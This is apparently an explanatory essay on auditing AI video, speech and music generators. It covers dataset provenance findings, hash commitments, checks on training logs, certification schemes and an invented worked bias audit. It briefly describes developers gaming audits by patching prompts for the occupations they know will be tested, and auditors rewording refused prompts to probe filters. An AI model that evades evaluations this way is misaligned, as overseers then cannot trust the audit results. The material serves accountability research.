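Outsiders can fill in part of such a sheet for datasets that anyone can download. For *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), Longpre, Singh and other volunteer researchers in the Data Provenance Initiative examined 95 speech datasets with 775,000 hours of recordings and 104 video datasets with 1.13 million hours. People often drop the licence when they repackage a dataset, so the volunteers traced each one back by hand through code repositories, papers and websites.

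YouTube supplied 71% of the video data and 69% of the speech data. The paper also reports nearly a million hours of each from YouTube, which cannot be right for speech if the total is 775,000 hours. Either way, YouTube is by far the largest source. Before 2018, speech researchers relied more on audiobooks, phone calls and purpose-made recordings.

The findings on permission are the most useful for anyone reading a developer's datasheet:

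| | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets whose own licence rules out commercial use | 33% | 32% |
| Hours under such a licence | 26% | 33% |
| Hours with a non-commercial restriction on at least one source | 78% | 99% |
| Hours with a permissive or missing licence but a restricted source | 55% | 65% |
| Datasets with no licence information | 14% | 36% |

A developer who checked only the dataset's licence could therefore believe it had permission for material whose source forbids commercial use. On YouTube, a common example, an uploader can choose a permissive licence for a video, but YouTube's terms still forbid outside companies from crawling the site. Longpre and colleagues leave open whether courts would enforce such terms, so these percentages measure conflicts between dataset licences and source terms, not violations of the law.

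The volunteers also recorded where the datasets' creators are based. Organisations in Africa and South America account for less than 0.2% of the hours of either video or speech, while those in North America and Europe account for about 60% of each. The volunteers measured the imbalance between countries with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every country has the same share and close to 1 if one country has nearly everything. It would be 0.81 if one of ten countries had 91% and the other nine had 1% each. The audit found 0.74 for video and 0.86 for speech, with no significant improvement since 2013.

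These regional figures are based on where the organisations that compiled the data have their headquarters, so a collection of Kenyan speech compiled by a Boston organisation would count as American. The speech datasets in the audit were chosen mainly for speech recognition, although developers can reuse them to train voice generators. The audit does not cover music, and it cannot show what is in the private training data for Veo or ElevenLabs.

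### Labelling the people in a collection

The field for speakers and performers is the most expensive to fill in and the most sensitive. If two people each spent 30 seconds on every clip, labelling 100 million clips would take about 1.7 million hours. Labelling a random sample of 10,000 would take about 167 hours and cost roughly $4,200 at $25 an hour.

Software would be cheaper, but its errors can swamp a small group:

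observed share = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the group's true share, h is the proportion of its members that the software recognises, and f is the proportion of other people it wrongly puts in the group. If p is 1%, h is 90% and f is 5%, the software reports 5.85%, nearly six times the true figure. A reader who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

p = (observed share − f) ÷ (h − f)

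However, the correction is sensitive to errors in f. If f were really 4%, the same observed share would mean that the group made up about 2.2% of the collection. Developers should therefore use human labels for small groups.

The privacy risk comes mostly from labels attached to individual files. A leaked table linking recognisable voices to ethnicity or disability could help someone harass the speakers, and European data protection law treats information about ethnic origin as especially sensitive. A developer can reduce the risk by labelling only a sample and deleting the individual labels after counting them. Nobody can check the count once the labels are deleted, so the developer should keep them under restricted access until an auditor has seen them. A company that commissions recordings can ask the speakers to describe themselves and let them decline.

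### Committing to a file list

A developer could fill in a datasheet honestly and then quietly edit its file list if sued. A cryptographic commitment guards against this. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes it as a way to lock a large piece of data into a short fingerprint. The developer runs each record through a hash function, which turns any input into a short code and produces a completely different code if a single character changes.

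In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), each record includes the item's source, its licence and a code for how the developer processed it. A tiny version for four recordings, with invented codes, might look like this:

| Record | Code |
|---|---|
| Rain on a roof; Freesound; Creative Commons | 7c1 |
| Harbour at night; Freesound; Creative Commons | e40 |
| Wedding song; record label; licensed 2025 | 29b |
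| Drum solo; commissioned; company owns it | d85 |

The developer hashes the first two codes together to get 5fa, and the last two to get b16. It then hashes 5fa and b16 together to get 903, and publishes only that final code. Real codes are much longer, so that nobody can find two lists that produce the same final code.

Suppose an auditor later asks whether the wedding song is on the list. The developer shows the song's record and the codes d85 and 5fa. The auditor hashes the record to get 29b, combines it with d85 to get b16, and combines that with 5fa to get 903, which matches the published code. If the developer had changed "licensed 2025" to "licensed 2023" after publication, the result would not match. The auditor sees none of the other records. For a list of 100 million files, the developer would need to supply only 27 codes.

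The commitment shows that the list has not changed since publication, but not that it was true or complete. If the developer had left out a fifth file, a pirated film, 903 would still be a valid code for the other four. The label might also never have licensed the wedding song. A musician can't use the codes to search for a recording unless the developer kept an identical copy, because a compressed version of the same song has a different code. Finding such versions would still require audio fingerprinting.

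### Checking the list against the training run

To detect omitted files, a verifier has to connect the list to the training itself. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could easily cheat by training first on a private scraped collection and then on the approved one. Repeating the whole training run would expose this but cost as much as the original.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for a cheaper method. In their scheme, the developer uses the hash codes of all the files to set the model's random starting point and the order in which it sees the data. Changing one file would change both, so the developer cannot easily invent another dataset that leads to the same finished model. The developer also saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds, and gives them to the verifier along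 with the data. For any item, the verifier then computes

memorisation = average error on unused items − error on this item

A language model does unusually well on text it has just seen. Memorisation of a passage can be measured as the average error on unused text minus the error on that passage. If the average is 3.2, and the error on the passage falls from 3.1 to 2.9 between two checkpoints, memorisation rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A rise at the point where the developer claims to have used the passage supports the claim. If there is no rise, the verifier can retrain that part of the model and compare the results. Testing 1% of the data takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any retraining.

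This method is good at detecting files that a developer falsely claims to have used, but much weaker at detecting undeclared files, because the verifier cannot test an item nobody has mentioned. Retraining can reveal large additions, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that it misses small ones and that the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. For example, a 12-track album would be about 0.00001% of the files in a collection of 100 million songs.

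*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that runs during training and makes undeclared data harder to hide. For every update, it records codes for the batch of data used and for the model before and after. It links these records in a chain, so a developer cannot remove one without breaking the rest. It also replays a random sample of updates to check that each recorded batch produces the recorded change. In tests on language models, the software replayed only 1% of the updates and almost always detected added text when there was enough of it to poison a model. Using the software made training a model with 2 billion parameters take at most 19% longer.

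Small additions remain a problem. If replay is the only way to catch a false record, and the developer falsifies k updates, then

chance of catching at least one = 1 − 0.99ᵏ

The chance of detection is about 95% with 300 false updates and 1% with one. A developer probably could not hide a large library of pirated films this way, though it might hide a single album. Replaying more updates would make detection more likely but would slow training.

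Liu and Sharma also assume that the developer cannot tamper with a disguised program running on the developer's own machines. A verifier needs at least the finished model to check a certificate, so a customer with only API access could not verify anything about Veo. An auditor with confidential access to Google's model and data could, if Google had run such software during training. Neither team tested a video or music generator.

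A more ambitious approach from cryptography is the zero-knowledge proof, which lets a developer prove a statement about data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to its training data and model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can later request a calculation on the hidden data, such as the share of clips in French, and receive the answer with a proof that it is correct.

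These proofs are still far too slow for large models. Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes for a language model with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as running the step. At three minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take three weeks, and proving that a model was trained from scratch would take far longer. Special processors that certify their own calculations are much faster, but then the auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

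Even a perfect proof of training takes as given the dataset the developer commits to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), like earlier work on such proofs, does not consider attacks that use forged datasets. *ZKPROV* (2025) requires an authenticated dataset. A record label could then vouch for the catalogue it had licensed to a music service, but not for files it had never seen, including those used to train an older model whose songs the service used as training data.

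### Fairly Trained's certificates

Customers who want some assurance can look for a certificate from Fairly Trained, a non-profit run by Ed Newton-Rex. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be licensed for training, openly licensed, in the public domain or owned by the developer. The same rule applies to any outside model in the system and to any model that generated synthetic data. In principle, this rules out training a new model on songs generated by an older model that was trained on unlicensed music, as Universal and Sony accuse Suno of doing.

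Fairly Trained lists the music services Beatoven.ai, Boomy and Endel among its certified companies. Voicemod was the first speech and singing company to qualify, according to Fairly Trained's *Announcing our newly certified models (including LLM & speech) and new supporters*. Fairly Trained's *Updating our individual model certification* explains that a developer can certify one of several models in a product, so buyers should check whether a certificate covers the whole service or only one component.

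Applicants describe their data and record-keeping in writing. Fairly Trained reviews the submission, sometimes asks for more information, and repeats the evaluation every year. Its description of the process does not mention inspecting files or training logs. The largest companies pay $6,500 in the first year, which would buy about four days of an auditor's time at $1,500 a day. A dishonest applicant could leave a scraped collection out of its submission, and Fairly Trained would probably not find out unless an employee or a lawsuit revealed it. Fairly Trained says in *Why focus only on consent, rather than compensation and credit?* that it expects companies to report changes in their practices and reserves the right to withdraw a certificate if new information emerges.

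The certificate also accepts permission from a label or stock library on behalf of the people who made the recordings. Modrzejewski and colleagues caution that commercial agreements do not by themselves show that musicians consented or received fair pay. The certificate also covers permission, not bias, so a service could license every recording it uses and still have almost no ghazals in its training data.

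### The case for deeper access

Auditors with enough access could look for the omitted files themselves and find out why a service's outputs are skewed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testing inputs and outputs is not enough. One reason, which applies directly to video services, is that an outsider cannot study the input and output filters separately from the model. Another is that a developer who knows the test can fix the results without fixing the system. For example, if Google learned that an auditor would test 20 occupations, including surgeons, it could add a rule for each one to a prompt rewriter. The service would then show a balance of male and female surgeons, but might still show only men in an untested occupation such as anaesthetist.

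Casper and colleagues distinguish white-box access to the model from what they call "outside-the-box" access to its code, data, documentation and internal test results. Outside-the-box access may matter more for questions of bias. For example, records of who rated a video model's clips might show that most of the raters lived in one country, which the model's parameters would not reveal.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for output tests. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, since outputs show how the system behaves, and notes that this access carries fewer risks than deeper access. The two papers are compatible. Google went further in 2021, when it told European legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. That claim is reasonable for measuring how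 many women customers see among generated surgeons, but wrong for finding out whether a filter removed some of them.

### Who carries out audits, and of what

Independent researchers can lose their accounts for tests that break a company's terms of service. In 2024, Shayne Longpre, a lead author of the dataset audit, and another group of researchers proposed a safe harbour under which companies would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith and follow agreed rules for reporting problems. An independent body could decide who qualifies, so that a company could not exclude its critics. The safe harbour would protect an auditor who reworded refused prompts to test a filter, but would not give them access to the clips the filter blocked.

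A law or contract could give professional auditors that kind of access, but the new legal duties mostly address other risks. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Like California's SB 53, it targets severe risks from the most powerful models. An auditor could probably satisfy it without examining who appears in any Veo clips, and specialist companies such as Suno and ElevenLabs are unlikely to count as large frontier developers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also calls for outside testing and for evaluators inside the leading laboratories, but he too focuses on the most capable models.

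Legislators could extend these duties to bias and training data, or a regulator could order a separate audit. Either way, someone would have to decide what the auditors may see and what they may publish.

### A worked audit of a video service

Suppose a regulator wants to know why a video service shows more men than women when customers ask for "a surgeon". It could send three vetted auditors to the developer's offices to work on computers without internet access. Casper and colleagues compare this arrangement with nuclear inspections, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Auditors could instead run their tests remotely through an interface that doesn't let them copy the model.

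Before the audit starts, the developer commits to its file index, and the auditors commit to their list of prompts in the same way, without revealing it. This prevents the developer from preparing for particular prompts and the auditors from dropping an inconvenient one later.

The auditors first search the index for clips of surgeons, then draw 1,000 at random and count the women. They also check whether the index is complete. If it lists 100 million clips and the developer says it trained on them four times, the training logs should show about 400 million readings. If the logs show 520 million, 120 million would be unexplained. The auditors can also compare the index with download records, storage bills and supplier contracts, since it would be harder for a developer to falsify all of these consistently than to omit a folder from the index.

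They then generate 400 clips of "a surgeon" with prompt rewriting switched on, and another 400 with the same seeds and rewriting switched off. The output filter stays off during generation. Afterwards they run the saved clips through it and record which ones it blocks. They also generate 400 clips from a checkpoint that the developer saved before tuning the model on people's preferences. At Veo 3.1's list price, all 1,200 clips would cost $3,840.

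The table shows a set of invented results.

| What the auditors measured | Share of surgeons who are women |
|---|---|
| Training clips | 35% |
| Model before preference tuning, without rewriting or filter | 34% |
| Finished model, without rewriting or filter | 22% |
| Finished model with rewriting | 46% |
| Finished model with rewriting and filter | 41% |

Preference tuning lowered the share of clips with women by 12 percentage points, and rewriting raised it by 24. The filter then blocked 46 of the 184 clips with women and 16 of the 216 with men, leaving 138 with women and 200 with men. All three effects are too large to be due to chance. An outsider would see only the final 41% and might conclude that the model had a mild skew. The developer would know to look first at its raters' choices and the filter's treatment of women, and could leave the footage alone for now.

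The auditors would learn what customers see for this prompt in this version of the service, and how much the rewriter, the filter and the tuning each contribute to it. They would also learn the share of women among surgeons in the indexed footage, to within about 3 percentage points. If a film-maker asked whether her work was in the collection, the auditors could search for it with fingerprinting software.

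The audit would leave some questions open. The close match between the footage (35%) and the untuned model (34%) suggests that the model learned its proportions from the footage, but opposite biases could have cancelled out, for instance if the captions favoured men and the text encoder favoured women. Only retraining could rule this out. The log comparison makes a large omission from the index unlikely but does not prove that the index is complete. The auditors could report that a contract covers a recording, but a court might disagree about what the contract permits. The auditors would also have no authority to decide whether the share of women should be 35%, 50% or the share in the local workforce.

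The auditors would publish totals and keep the index private. But if they reported the hours of medical footage before and after one library's contract ended, a competitor could subtract the two figures to learn how much that library had supplied. Rounding the figures or reporting ranges would prevent most such inferences.

### Objections to independent audits

Developers worry that auditors will leak their secrets, since even an auditor who takes no files home will remember how a company filters its footage. Casper and colleagues reply that financial auditors face the same problem, and that confidentiality clauses, training and legal penalties keep it manageable. They add that employees may be the greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. Udio's opponents in court have already been able to inspect its training data under similar restrictions. An auditor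 could still reconstruct parts of a model from certain internal measurements, so Casper and colleagues suggest a procedure for developers to challenge individual requests.

Cost is a stronger objection for small companies. Three auditors working for four weeks at $1,500 a day each would cost $90,000, which is negligible for Google but significant for a start-up with ten employees. A regulator could require full audits only above a certain number of users and accept datasheets from everyone else, subject to spot checks. Small companies with licensed collections also have less to inspect. Exempting companies by revenue alone would be a mistake, though, because a small voice company can supply the voices for many other companies' products.

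If the developer chooses and pays the auditors, they have a reason to go easy on it, because they could lose next year's contract over a harsh report. American law already restricts conflicts of interest among financial auditors, and Casper and colleagues suggest it as a precedent. A stronger arrangement would have the regulator assign the auditors and pay them from fees charged to every large developer. The developer would still control access to its building and computers, and much of what the auditors are told. Auditors should therefore be able to choose their own samples and report publicly when a company refuses a request.

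Customers may also read "audited" as "unbiased". An audit that tests English prompts about surgeons doesn't show how the system handles Hindi prompts about nurses, but a company could still advertise that audit when selling the system for the untested use. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had and which methods they used. A report should include those details and give measurements instead of a pass mark. It should also expire when the developer changes the model, the rewriter or the filter. Since that can happen within weeks, the full audit might need to be annual, with a subset of its prompts and seeds rerun after every update.
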